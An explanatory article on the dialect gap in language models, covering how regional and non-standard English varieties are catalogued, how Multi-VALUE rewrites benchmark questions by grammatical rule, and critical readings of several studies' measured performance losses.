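# How well language models handle regional and non-standard varieties of English

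## English varieties and how a performance gap is measured

Researchers test large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Most English benchmarks are in Standard American English (SAE), the edited variety taught in American schools, but a large share of English users speak or write another variety. *The Hrunting of AI* (Li and de Wynter, 2026) cites estimates of 370 million first-language and 978 million second-language English speakers, spread over many regional and social varieties. If a model answers a question correctly in SAE but fails when someone in Lagos or Singapore asks the same thing in the local English, its benchmark score overstates how well it works for that person. The dialect gap is the difference between a model's score in SAE and its score on the same questions in another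 variety.

Researchers have measured this gap for several varieties and many models, and have looked for its causes. One possible cause is the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Developers choose the example answers and the judges for this training, and their choices may suit some speakers better than others.

### Varieties and errors

A variety is a form of a language that a group of speakers shares. *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) uses the usual definition of a dialect in linguistics, which is a set of features that tend to occur together across a group of speakers. A dropped verb is therefore a sign of a dialect when a whole community drops it in the same grammatical positions, but not when it is dropped once in a single message.

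"Non-standard" means only that a variety differs from the standard in grammar, vocabulary or spelling. In December 1996 the school board of Oakland, California, decided to recognise many of its African American students' speech and consider it when teaching Standard English. In the public debate that followed, the Linguistic Society of America's *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997) called African American English (AAE) "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties" and rejected labels such as "broken English". The society added that people usually distinguish languages from dialects on social and political grounds. For example, many people regard varieties of Chinese as dialects although their speakers cannot understand each other, while Swedish and Norwegian count as two languages although their speakers generally can.

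The uninflected "be" in AAE is an example of a rule-governed feature. It marks a habit, which SAE needs an adverb such as "always" to express. Green's *Datapoint African American English/Uses of the habitual marker*, an entry in an online atlas of contact languages, gives the example "She be telling people she eight", which in SAE is "She is always telling people she is eight". A reader who takes "be" for a misspelt "is" will wrongly think that the girl is telling people now. AAE speakers can also leave out "is" and "are" in many positions, as in "She a teacher" for "She is a teacher" (Green's *Example 14-92*). The omission is optional, so one speaker may use both forms.

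Linguists have catalogued such features in the Electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English, or eWAVE. According to Kortmann, Lunkenheimer and Ehret, in *eWAVE 3.0*, the atlas covers 235 grammatical features in 51 varieties of English and 26 English-based pidgins and creoles, with 84 specialists contributing. For each variety a specialist gives each feature a letter:

- A: pervasive or obligatory
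- B: neither pervasive nor extremely rare
- C: present but extremely rare
- D: known to be absent

One further mark is for features that cannot apply to a variety, and another is for features that lack information. Ratings can differ even between closely related varieties. For example, habitual "be" is rated B in eWAVE's *Datapoint Rural African American Vernacular English/Invariant be as habitual marker* and C in its entry for Earlier African American Vernacular English.

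The editors also convert the letter ratings into numbers. A feature's "pervasiveness" is the number of A ratings, plus 0.6 times the B ratings, plus 0.3 times the C ratings, divided by the number of varieties that have the feature. A feature with ten As, ten Bs and twenty Cs would score (10 + 6 + 6) / 40, or 55%. Kortmann, Lunkenheimer and Ehret, in their *Introduction* to the atlas, call these weights one choice among many, since the specialists did not all distinguish A, B and C in the same way. Most of the ratings are one expert's judgement, because many varieties have little or no corpus data. The atlas also describes spontaneous speech, whereas people mostly type to language models. It is still the best available record of which grammatical features occur in which variety, and much of the testing relies on it.

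### Indian English, Nigerian English and Singlish

Indian English belongs to the group that Kortmann and colleagues call indigenised second-language varieties. Most of these arrived under colonial rule, typically through schools, and are still used in education and official life, although few people speak them as a first language. A familiar feature of Indian English is the fixed question tag, as in "You are leaving tomorrow, isn't it?", where SAE has "aren't you?". The vocabulary also differs. For example, "They preponed the meeting" means they moved it to an earlier time. The eWAVE editors point out that the name "Indian English" covers a great deal of regional variation.

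Nigerian English has a similar history. In *Nigerian English*, Ugwuanyi and Aboh (2025) think that it may have well over a hundred million speakers, though nobody knows the exact number. They describe the educated, urban form, in which people say "we bought a lot of furnitures" (SAE: "a lot of furniture") and "Are you hearing me?" (SAE: "Can you hear me?"). Some of the differences could change the answer to a test question. "Next tomorrow" means the day after tomorrow. A Nigerian speaker may answer "Hasn't he come?" with "Yes" to confirm that he has not come, where an SAE speaker would say "No". This educated form is a standard within Nigeria and counts as non-standard here only because the benchmarks use SAE as their baseline.

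Nigerian Pidgin is distinct from Nigerian English, and studies that mix the two are hard to interpret. The *Survey chapter* on Nigerian Pidgin in APiCS (the Atlas of Pidgin and Creole Language Structures, the source of the AAE examples above) puts its speakers at over 75 million and treats it as a separate code from Standard Nigerian English, with its own pronouns, tense markers and use of tone. "À si mòto" can mean "I saw a car", "I saw the car" or "I saw cars", because marking number on the noun is optional. An SAE reader can follow nearly all of the Nigerian English sentences above without help but cannot do the same with Pidgin, so a low score on Pidgin is weak evidence about how well a model handles Nigerian English.

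Singlish, or Colloquial Singapore English, is at the opposite end of a continuum from standard Singapore English. APiCS describes the colloquial end as combining strong elements of Chinese grammar with mostly English words and many from Malay and Hokkien, a southern Chinese language. Lim and Ansaldo, in *Datapoint Singlish/Aspect markers and inchoative meaning*, give the example "The patient eat food already", meaning that the patient has started to eat. A reader who applies SAE grammar will probably conclude that the patient has finished eating. The government discourages Singlish, but its speakers value it as a mark of Singaporean identity, according to eWAVE's *Colloquial Singapore English (Singlish)*.

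### Where the test sentences come from

The cleanest way to measure a performance gap is with parallel prompts, two versions of a question that have the same meaning and correct answer and differ only in the variety of English. Researchers can obtain these prompts in several ways, each with a drawback.

A program such as Multi-VALUE can do the rewriting by applying transformation rules, each of which puts one eWAVE feature into an SAE sentence. The meaning should stay the same, so the original answer key still applies, and a researcher can introduce a single feature to measure how it affects the model's score. But the rules change only grammar, not vocabulary, so they never produce expressions like "next tomorrow". They can also produce sentences that nobody would say. Indian English speakers accepted 66.1% of the rewritten questions that Ziems and colleagues showed them. A model's errors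 on such text may come as much from the unnatural wording as from the dialect.

The second method is to ask a language model for the rewrite. This is cheap, and it can change vocabulary and spelling as well as grammar, but it gives researchers less control. The model may alter a fact, make the question easier, or write a caricature of the variety. Quality also depends heavily on the variety. Li and de Wynter had models answer prompts in several dialects and asked native speakers to grade the replies on a rubric that covered accuracy, following the prompt, and the dialect itself. Claude Opus 4.1 passed on 96.4% of its AAE replies and 58.3% of its Cornish English replies. When the tested models' AAE replies failed, it was usually because they were not in AAE, and many had slipped into standard English. The experiment graded replies, so it is only indirect evidence about rewritten questions.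 But a model that also slipped into standard English when rewriting questions would produce "dialect" prompts that are partly SAE, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. Testing a model on its own version of a dialect is also somewhat circular.

Finally, speakers can supply the text. If they rewrite existing questions, as AAE speakers did for the reasoning benchmark ReDial, the result is parallel and natural, but the work takes money and time, which keeps such sets small. Speakers also differ among themselves. In Li and de Wynter's study, agreement between graders was 0.98 for AAE and 0.51 for Cornish English, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

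Researchers can instead compare varieties using unscripted conversation. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, used transcripts of a word-guessing game played by Americans, Indians and Nigerians. Such transcripts are closer to real use than parallel texts, but the groups no longer say the same things. If one group gave vaguer hints or talked about things that are rarer in the training data, a lower score for that group would reflect more than its grammar.

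My own ranking would be beside the point for any single result: agreement between methods is what counts.

### Measuring the gap

The absolute dialect gap is the SAE score minus the score in the other variety, in percentage points. The relative gap is that difference divided by the SAE score. A model that scores 80% in SAE and 72% in Singlish has an absolute gap of 8 points and a relative gap of 10%. If the scores are 20% and 12%, the absolute gap is still 8 points, but the relative gap is 40%.

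Neither number is much use without the scores used to calculate it. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses gets about 25% in every variety, so its gap is about zero even though it understands none of them. Scores near 100% also leave little room for a gap.

A gap of a few points may also be due to chance, and parallel prompts make it much easier to tell whether it is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model answers 1,000 questions in both versions and gets 70% right in SAE and 67% in Indian English. If the two scores came from unrelated sets of questions, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 15% of the time (a p-value of about 0.15).

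But both versions use the same questions, and most of the uncertainty in that calculation comes from some questions being harder than others. McNemar's test removes this uncertainty by ignoring every question on which the two versions had the same outcome. Suppose the model answered 640 questions correctly in both versions and 270 incorrectly in both. That leaves 60 it got right only in SAE and 30 only in Indian English. If the variety made no difference, these 90 should split about evenly. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum, (60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 10. This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.002, so by this test the same 3-point difference is strong evidence of a real gap.

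The method also works when a model answers the same prompt differently on two occasions, because such changes add equally to both counts on average. It can't be used for free conversation, where no Nigerian transcript has a matching American version.

### Before and after training

Developers build an assistant in stages, starting with a base model that has learned only to predict the next piece of text, using text mostly from the internet. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions.

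In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the base model on prompts paired with good answers until it responds to instructions instead of continuing them. People write some of these answers, and other language models generate the rest.

Preference tuning follows SFT and requires judgements of which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first use these judgements to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score meant to predict how much a person would like the answer. The assistant then produces answers, and the training algorithm adjusts it towards the ones that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the assistant to make the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. The judgements can also come from a language model,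 and GPT-4 supplied the preference data for three of the four chat models that Ryan and colleagues studied.

Alignment training consists of SFT and preference tuning. Either stage could put a dialect at a disadvantage, for example because the SFT prompts contain little of it or because the judges rate it lower. To measure the effect of each stage separately, researchers need copies of the model from before, between and after the two stages. Such copies exist for the assistant Zephyr-7B-beta, from the base model Mistral 7B through an SFT version to the final one. Meta never released the SFT version of Llama 2 Chat, so outsiders can measure only the combined effect of its alignment training.

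A gap in the finished assistant may already have existed in the base model, so testing whether training caused it requires comparing the gap before and after training. The change is the SAE score minus the dialect score after training, minus the same difference before training. A positive result means the absolute gap grew. The result also equals the improvement in the SAE score minus the improvement in the dialect score, so it can be positive even when both scores improved.

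Here is a case with invented scores:

| | SAE score | Dialect score | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 15% | 5 points | 25% |
| After training | 60% | 51% | 9 points | 15% |

Training raised accuracy from 20% to 60% for speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and from 15% to 51% for dialect speakers. Both groups are much better off, but the absolute gap between them widened by 4 points, from 5 to 9. The relative gap in correct answers shrank, because dialect speakers used to get 75% as many correct answers as SAE speakers and now get 85%. The relative gap in wrong answers grew, from about 6% more for dialect speakers before training (85 against 80 per hundred questions) to about 23% more afterwards (49 against 40).

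All of these descriptions are accurate, so a paper could truthfully report that training "reduced" or "increased" the disparity, depending on which one it used. The absolute gap is the easiest for a user to understand because it shows how many more questions in a hundred go wrong because of the variety they are in. However, a base model that can hardly do the task in any variety has almost no room for a gap, so the gap is likely to widen somewhat once training makes the model competent.

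## Multi-VALUE and the rewriting of test questions by grammatical rule

Much of the testing on regional English relies on Multi-VALUE, which has 189 rules for rewriting text in 50 varieties. A researcher can run an existing benchmark through it and get parallel prompts in Appalachian, Indian or Nigerian English without hiring speakers. The usefulness of the resulting scores depends on how the rules work and how speakers judged the output.

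### How a rule works

Ziems and colleagues started from the 235 features in eWAVE and wrote a rule for each feature that a program could add to a sentence without further context. This excluded features such as some varieties' separate pronouns for groups of two, three and four people, because "they" in Standard American English doesn't show the size of the group. The rules still cover at least 80% of the recorded features of every variety. The team left out creoles because other English speakers can't easily understand them.

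Swapping one word for another is rarely enough, since the same word can have several grammatical functions. The program therefore parses the sentence first, using an open-source tool that labels each word's part of speech and its relation to the other words. A rule applies only where the parse has the right structure. For example, the rule for the Singlish passive with "give" requires a passive verb with a subject and an agent, as in "John was scolded by his boss". It keeps the subject, adds "give" and then the agent, and puts the verb last in its plain form, which produces "John give his boss scold".

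The program applies a variety's rules one after another, and the eWAVE ratings set how often it applies each one. It applies a feature rated A wherever the feature fits, one rated B 60% of the time, and one rated C 30% of the time. It never applies features that eWAVE lists as absent or has no information on.

The table below applies three actual rules from the Indian English set to a question. The question and the order of the steps are only illustrative.

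| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| (SAE original) | When is she coming to the office? |
| Drop the auxiliary verb after a question word | When she coming to the office? |
| Drop "the" | When she coming to office? |
| Drop the preposition | When she coming office? |

The question still has the same answer. The program won't always apply all three features. If all had B ratings, it would produce the last version about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6).

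Multi-VALUE also logs its changes. In the demonstration for *value-nlp*, the toolkit that contains Multi-VALUE, "I talked with them yesterday" becomes "I done talked with them yesterday" in a group of dialects from the south-eastern United States. The log records the position of the change and the name of the rule that produced it.

### What speakers thought of the output

To check the rules, Ziems and colleagues recruited 72 speakers of ten varieties online and showed them about 19,000 sentence pairs, with three people judging each pair. Ninety-two rules came up often enough to get a score, which left 97 without one. By majority vote, speakers found no errors in 55 of the scored rules, and the least accurate rule was right 81.8% of the time.

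These figures are less reassuring than they look. Of the 72 speakers, 29 spoke Chicano English, 11 spoke Indian English and just one spoke urban AAE. None spoke Singlish or Nigerian English. Multi-VALUE counts 52 of its 67 Singlish rules as validated, so speakers of other varieties that share those features must have validated them, and they may accept constructions that Singlish speakers would reject.

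Speakers also accepted whole rewritten questions less often than changes made by a single rule. They accepted 66.1% of the Indian English questions, against 82.7% for Chicano English. The team attributes this difference to Indian English having more features to insert, since the program changed 85.4% of the questions for Indian English and 21.6% for Chicano English. But errors in individual changes probably don't fully explain the lower acceptance. If each change were right 95% of the time, a question would need eight changes before its chance of being right fell to 66%, and conversational questions are usually too short for that. Some changes that are fine separately probably sound odd together.

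*VALUE* (Ziems, Chen and colleagues, 2022), the forerunner of Multi-VALUE, covered only AAE but involved speakers more closely. The researchers wrote rules for 11 features and asked AAE speakers in Atlanta to help design the checks. Three speakers judged each of 2,556 sentence pairs. Every rule they checked scored above 91% by majority vote, but unanimous approval ranged from 57.9% to 85.3%. The speakers disagreed less about grammar than about what someone could say in a given social setting, so the researchers added a separate question about that. Some speakers also objected to spellings that the researchers had taken from the linguistics literature, such as "dey" for "there are".

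VALUE changed vocabulary as well as grammar, using 1,988 word pairs (for example, "dope" for "rad") that the researchers extracted from tweets and filtered by hand. Multi-VALUE has no such list because many of its 50 varieties lack the text needed to compile one.

### The original experiments

The first results come from models that are now outdated for these tasks. VALUE tested RoBERTa-base, a 2019 model with 125 million parameters that needs separate training for each task. After training on SAE, it classified film reviews as positive or negative with 94.6% accuracy in SAE and 92.4% in AAE. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, it scored 83.6% in SAE and 82.8% in AAE. These gaps are small, and on one of the smaller tasks the AAE score was higher.

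VALUE then inserted one feature at a time into MNLI sentences that RoBERTa had classified correctly. Double negatives ("He don't have no camera") made 6.9% of those correct answers wrong, often because the model mistook an unrelated statement for a contradiction. Verbs without the usual endings ("She study linguistics") made only 2.9% wrong. Both rates exclude sentences that RoBERTa got wrong in SAE but right after the change, so the net loss in accuracy would be smaller.

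The Multi-VALUE experiments (2022) covered more varieties and harder tasks, and found much larger gaps:

| Variety | Question answering (RoBERTa-base, F1) | Database queries (T5-3B, % with correct result) | Translation into German (NLLB-1.3B, BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 81.8 | 75.6 | 42.6 |
| Chicano English | 81.5 | 73.4 | 40.6 |
| Appalachian English | 79.1 | 69.3 | 37.5 |
| Urban AAE | 76.6 | 66.9 | 34.2 |
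| Indian English | 76.1 | 66.5 | 29.4 |
| Singlish | 68.8 | 64.9 | 25.3 |

F1 and BLEU measure, on a scale of 0 to 100, how closely a model's wording matches a reference answer or translation. In the first two tasks, the researchers rewrote the question but not the passage or database, as if a dialect speaker were looking something up in a Standard English source.

The varieties rank in the same order in all three columns. That order probably reflects how much the program changes the text as well as how well the models handle each variety. Chicano English has few common features that SAE lacks, while Singlish has many obligatory ones. Singlish also has the largest gaps, and no Singlish speaker had checked its sentences. In the question-answering test, the questions form a conversation, so a mistake on one can cause mistakes on later ones, even those the program left unchanged.

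Ziems and colleagues checked how much the unnatural wording matters for Indian English by running the test again after speakers had corrected the faulty questions or removed the errors. RoBERTa's score rose from 76.1 to 77.7, cutting the gap from 5.7 points to 4.1. So more than a quarter of the original gap came from rewrites that speakers would not accept. The corrected questions still began as program output, and they may not be what an Indian English speaker would have typed unprompted.

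### Training on rule-made text

The same rules can produce training data. When Ziems and colleagues trained RoBERTa on questions rewritten into Singlish, its Singlish score rose from 68.8 to 80.2. Training on Indian English data raised its score on the speaker-corrected questions from 77.7 to 80.5. The second result is more useful because it suggests that the model learned something about Indian English grammar and not just the program's rewriting patterns.

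This approach needs new training for every combination of task and variety. Two later projects tried to avoid that with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that researchers train while leaving the original model unchanged.

Held, Ziems and Yang (2023), in *TADA*, trained one adapter per variety on 1,000 rule-made sentence pairs. Training pushed the model's internal representation of each dialect sentence towards its representation of the SAE original, so that the same adapter could then work with any task. They tested it with RoBERTa-base on seven language-understanding tasks, on which the model averaged 83.5 in SAE:

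| Variety | Average without adapter | Average with adapter |
|---|---|---|
| AAE | 74.7 | 77.5 |
| Indian English | 74.4 | 74.7 |
| Nigerian English | 76.3 | 76.7 |
| Singlish | 70.9 | 74.8 |

Most of the gap remains, and for Indian and Nigerian English the adapter did almost nothing. The averages are also misleading, because one of the seven tasks, CoLA, is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. A model that rejects "She smart" is marked wrong even if it understands the sentence. CoLA also includes deliberately ungrammatical sentences, and it's unclear what an ungrammatical SAE sentence should become in AAE, so the VALUE team made no speaker-checked version of the task. Without CoLA, the AAE gap before the adapter is 2.9 points instead of 8.8, and the adapter narrows it by less than one point.

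In *DADA*, Liu, Held and Yang (2023) trained nearly 200 adapters, one for each grammatical rule, and added a layer that learned how much weight to give each adapter for a particular input. The system works without identifying the user's variety. This is an advantage because software is poor at telling English dialects apart and many speakers mix their features.

On MNLI with RoBERTa-base, DADA raised accuracy from 80.6% to 84.6% in Singlish, from 82.0% to 85.4% in Indian English and from 84.0% to 85.5% in African American English (AAE). Accuracy in Standard American English (SAE) rose slightly, from 86.6% to 87.2%, and the gap between SAE and Singlish fell from 6.0 points to 2.6. But ordinary training on the same mixture of rule-generated dialect features gave 85.0% in Singlish, 85.1% in Indian English and 84.4% in AAE. Most of the benefit seems to come from the training data, with DADA's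 adapters adding a little for AAE.

Liu and colleagues also tried simply telling ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo, in May 2023) that it was a native speaker of the dialect. Its scores on the AAE versions fell on all seven test sets, for example from 82.0% to 73.6% on matching questions to sentences that answer them. They give no SAE scores for ChatGPT, so the instruction may have made the model worse on SAE too.

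Both adapter projects trained and tested their models with the same family of rules. A model can do well on such a test by learning how the program changes sentences, and neither project has an equivalent of the speaker-corrected Indian English questions to rule that out.

### Disinformation detectors in 50 varieties

Researchers still use Multi-VALUE. *DIA-HARM* (Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues, April 2026) used it to test 16 programs that classify news and social media posts as true or false. The study rewrote texts from nine existing collections, producing about 195,000 samples in 50 varieties.

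Rewriting human-written texts lowered F1 by 1.4 to 3.6 points for nearly all the detectors trained on SAE examples. Rewriting AI-generated texts caused no such loss, perhaps because they contain telltale patterns that survive the rewriting. Six general language models with no training for the task did much worse. The best, Mistral-7B, scored 78.3, compared with about 97 for the best trained detectors. But all six are small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and several often failed to give a verdict, so their scores are weak evidence of how a large 2026 model would do.

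The researchers then retrained the detectors on rewritten texts, either alone or together with the SAE originals. These are the F1 scores on the rewritten test texts for eight of the ten retrained detectors (the other two barely moved):

| Detector | SAE training | Dialect training | SAE and dialect training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 87.3 | 97.1 | 96.9 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 83.3 | 85.4 | 79.7 |
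| DeBERTa-Large | 95.1 | 96.2 | 95.8 |
| mDeBERTa | 97.0 | 97.0 | 96.8 |
| BERT-Large | 97.2 | 96.9 | 95.8 |
| TextCNN | 95.1 | 92.1 | 92.5 |
| BiGRU | 96.1 | 91.2 | 92.0 |
| dEFEND | 94.8 | 88.6 | 87.5 |

Lucas and colleagues recommend dialect training largely because RoBERTa improved with it. The other results in the table give it little support, since most of the newer detectors hardly changed and the three oldest designs got clearly worse. Even RoBERTa's gain may have little to do with dialect. With SAE training alone, it already scored 96.3 on rewritten human texts and 99.5 on rewritten AI texts. It failed only when the data mixed human and AI texts, so dialect training may mostly have fixed that problem.

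Dialect training also changed the kind of errors detectors made. Detectors trained on SAE tended to miss false claims in the human-written dialect texts. After training on dialect alone, they were more likely to flag true posts as false in 43 of the 50 varieties, and after training on both SAE and dialect, in all 50. The false-alarm rate rose by 4.7 points with dialect alone and 11.3 points with both, though a single detector, dEFEND, accounts for much of the second increase. Missing fewer false claims in a dialect is a doubtful improvement if it comes from flagging more of its speakers' true posts.

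It is also unclear how well the texts represent the 50 varieties. The researchers had a language model pick out the dialect features in each rewritten text, then checked in eWAVE whether the variety has them. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, the human-written texts scored 0.20 and the AI-generated texts 0.10. Either the texts contain few recognisable features of the variety they stand for, or the language model is bad at spotting them. I would put little weight on the differences between individual varieties in this data.

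### The objection to rule-made text

The main objection, raised in the VALUE paper itself, is that the rewritten text may exaggerate the number of dialect features, because the researchers applied the rules as heavily as they could. Real speakers use more or fewer features depending on whom they are talking to. Some of the text may also look unnatural in writing, because the rules come from studies of speech. Multi-VALUE also leaves out vocabulary and conversational habits such as the Nigerian "Yes" in reply to a negative question.

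Of these faults, too many features should make the gap look bigger than it is, and missing vocabulary should make it look smaller. Lucas and colleagues call their results a lower bound because, they argue, natural dialect text would contain all the same grammar and more. But natural text may well contain less of that grammar, as the Indian English questions suggest, where the gap shrank once speakers had corrected the wording. In VALUE, RoBERTa scored slightly lower on speaker-approved AAE than on the rule-made version (82.1% against 82.8% on MNLI), although the two sets contained different sentences. This evidence is too thin to treat a gap on rule-made text as either an upper or a lower bound on the gap that speakers experience.

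Despite this objection, rules give researchers control. If a speaker rewrites a question freely and the model then gets it wrong, the cause could be an unfamiliar word, a verb form, the word order or a slight change of meaning. A rule can change one feature across thousands of sentences and leave everything else alone. This is how VALUE compared double negatives with missing verb endings, and how later studies trace performance losses in newer models to single rules.

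The VALUE team also compared its program with a neural network that rewrites text in another style. The network's output was more varied but less faithful, sometimes inventing details or dropping important ones. Rules are still the better tool for finding out which constructions cause a model trouble, but Ziems and colleagues themselves tell developers to test on natural text from the setting where they will deploy a product to decide whether it works for its users.

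## Knowledge and reasoning tests rewritten into many varieties

In 2025, three papers rewrote standard language-model tests into several varieties of English and used them to test much newer models than the RoBERTa of the early experiments. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues) applied Multi-VALUE's grammatical rules to the questions. *Trans-EnV* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, NeurIPS) had a language model add one grammatical feature at a time from written instructions. *EnDive* (Gupta, Cheung and colleagues) gave GPT-4o three example sentences in a dialect and had it rewrite the whole question.

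All three groups tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, which makes it possible to compare the methods on one model.

### Losses under grammatical rules

Pan and colleagues tested Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini on BoolQ (yes/no questions that people had typed into Google), SciQ (science exam questions) and MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects). They rewrote the questions and left the answer options and supporting passages alone. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy, in per cent, was:

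| Variety | BoolQ | SciQ | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 87.7 | 97.7 | 71.5 |
| Chicano English | 87.3 | 97.6 | 70.8 |
| Appalachian English | 86.4 | 97.2 | 70.5 |
| Southern US English | 85.9 | 97.2 | 70.2 |
| AAE | 85.9 | 97.0 | 69.7 |
| Indian English | 85.4 | 96.5 | 68.9 |
| Singlish | 84.6 | 96.1 | 68.7 |

The largest loss for any of the three models was 5.6 points, for Mistral 7B on BoolQ in Singlish.

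The paper's headline figure, a loss of up to 20%, comes from a different measure, which counts only the questions that a model answered correctly in SAE. It therefore misses any wrong answers that become right. On that measure Gemma 2B lost 21.6 points on MMLU in Singlish, although its overall score was 34.1% in both varieties. Of Gemma's roughly 3,960 right answers in SAE, about 850 became wrong in Singlish, and about as many wrong answers became right. A model that scores 34% on four-option questions is guessing much of the time, and almost any rewording would change which of its guesses were right.

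The paper's main results also overstate GPT-4o-mini's loss on MMLU in Chicano English, which is 1.1 points rather than 6.1. On the 6,772 questions that the rules changed, it got 66.5% right in SAE and 65.4% in Chicano English. The 6.1-point figure, more than twice its loss in Singlish, comes from comparing its Chicano English score on those questions with its SAE score on all the questions.

### Blaming single rules

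Pan and colleagues also applied one rule at a time, using rules that are obligatory in at least one of the varieties. These are some of the average losses over the three models, out of about 32,700 questions in all:

| Rule | Loss where it applies (points) | Questions where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| "It" for "there" | 3.1 | 1,629 |
| Tag "can or not" | 3.0 | 3,759 |
| Prepositional phrase moved to the front | 1.8 | 14,760 |
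| "Y'all" for "you" | 1.3 | 1,377 |
| Dropped preposition | 1.2 | 28,036 |
| Dropped "is" before a noun phrase | 1.0 | 5,911 |

GPT-4o-mini answered no to "is there a difference between maid of honour and chief bridesmaid" but yes when the question began "is it a difference". Dropping "the" rarely hurt performance.

Fixing three constructions ("it" for "there", "y'all" and the dropped "is") would recover perhaps a quarter of the loss in AAE. The paper concludes that they explain most of the loss in several dialects, but this is true only of the questions where each rule applies and that the model had got right in SAE. "It" for "there" applies to 5% of the questions and "y'all" to 4%. Averaged over all the questions, the three rules would together lower the AAE score by about 0.4 points, while the full set of AAE rules lowers it by about 1.4.

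### Three Singlish rules at once

To see how rules interact, Pan and colleagues took the cases where three Singlish rules could all apply. The first drops prepositions, the second drops "is" before a noun phrase, and the third puts "one" at the end of a relative clause, so that "the cake that John bought" becomes "the cake John bought one". They compared the loss from all three rules together with the sum of the separate losses. The joint loss was larger than the sum over all 4,452 cases (2.00 points against 1.21), but smaller over the 3,623 answered correctly in SAE (5.77 against 8.25).

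Turning the percentages back into numbers of answers shows why:

| Change | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositions dropped | 101 | 79 | 22 |
| "Is" dropped | 107 | 92 | 15 |
| "One" added | 91 | 74 | 17 |
| Sum of the three | 299 | 245 | 54 |
| All three at once | 209 | 120 | 89 |

Each rule mostly changes answers the model was unsure of, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. A question the model barely got right may go wrong under any of the three rules, so adding the rules' separate losses can count it three times. When all three rules apply together, it can be lost only once, which is why there are 209 losses instead of 299. The lucky gains overlap in the same way but fall much further, from 245 to 120, so the net loss rises from 54 to 89.

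The rules plausibly also make each other's effects worse, though the evidence is thin. A reader can restore the missing verb more easily in "Alpha emission a type of what?" than in "Alpha emission a type what?". But with 329 answers changing, chance alone could easily move the joint net loss by 18 in either direction, and the sum of the three separate losses is at least as uncertain. The joint loss may therefore exceed that sum by 35 only by chance.

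### A language model with instructions

Lee and colleagues took 18 regional dialects from eWAVE, including AAE, Irish English and Newfoundland English but none from India, Nigeria or Singapore. They used the features that eWAVE rates as pervasive or obligatory. For each feature, GPT-4 wrote a short guide with yes/no questions to decide whether the feature can apply to a sentence, and steps for changing the sentence if it can. Gemma-2-27B applied each dialect's guides in random order. After each change, Llama-3.3-70B compared the new version with the original, and the program discarded the change if the original meaning was lost.

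Another 20 varieties imitate learners of English from ten first-language backgrounds, each at a basic and an intermediate level. For these, the model also replaced difficult words. Learners drop many of these features as they improve, while dialect speakers have no reason to, so the learner and dialect scores should not be pooled. The team left out questions it could not simplify enough, including nearly half of MMLU at the basic level, so the learner and SAE scores do not cover the same questions.

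The seven models were Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini. Averaging the reported scores over the seven gives these losses, in points:

| Test | Regional dialects | Basic learners | Intermediate learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.7 | 15.8 | 13.3 |
| ARC (school science) | 0.9 | 11.1 | 11.5 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 1.5 | 7.7 | 6.9 |
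| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 2.0 | 19.5 | 16.5 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a likely ending) | 0.7 | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| WinoGrande (which of two things is meant) | 10.9 | 38.7 | 40.0 |

Lee and colleagues report that models lose an average of 1.3 points on dialect versions of the three knowledge tests and 4.7 points on those of the three reasoning tests. They conclude that dialect harms reasoning more, but nearly all of the difference comes from WinoGrande.

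The headline figure, a drop of "up to 46.3%", also comes from WinoGrande. The paper does not specify which result this is, but it matches Gemini 2.5 Pro's fall from 91.1% in SAE to an average of 44.8% over the ten basic learner varieties. The figure is therefore a drop in percentage points (the relative drop is 51%) and concerns learner English rather than regional dialects. Qwen2.5-72B had a larger drop on a single variety, losing 52.1 points on the English of intermediate learners whose first language is Spanish.

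A model that understood nothing and guessed between WinoGrande's two options would score about 50%, so a failure to understand learners does not easily explain a score of 44.8%. The prompt also allowed "none of the above", and the models may have chosen it because the rewritten sentence no longer fitted either option.

The maths scores also suggest that some questions were broken. In SAE the models scored between 91% and 96% on GSM8K. In the English of basic learners with Arabic as their first language, six of the seven scored between 67.8% and 70.8%, and GPT-4o-mini scored 64.9%. The rewriting probably made many of the questions they missed unanswerable, because the stronger models should have scored clearly higher if the English were only harder to follow. One sample in the paper turns "Joe has twice as many cars as Robert" into "Joe has twice many car Robert".

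Among the regional dialects, Newfoundland, Welsh and Irish English tended to score lowest. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because models have seen less text from places with fewer speakers. But the amount of rewriting also varied between dialects. On WinoGrande, the program applied an average of 7.6 features per question for Newfoundland English and 0.3 for the dialects of south-east England, where three quarters of the questions were unchanged. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.3% on the Newfoundland version and 90.0% on the south-east England version.

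To check the rewriting, Lee and colleagues had three graduate students with training in English grammar review 25 changes by Gemma-2-27B. The students approved 23. They judged whether each change followed the guide and kept the meaning, but were not asked whether a speaker of the dialect would say it. One sample they could see on screen changed "A company may become insolvent" to "A company may becomes insolvent". The guide's rule was to add "-s" to present-tense verbs, but "become" is an infinitive in that sentence.

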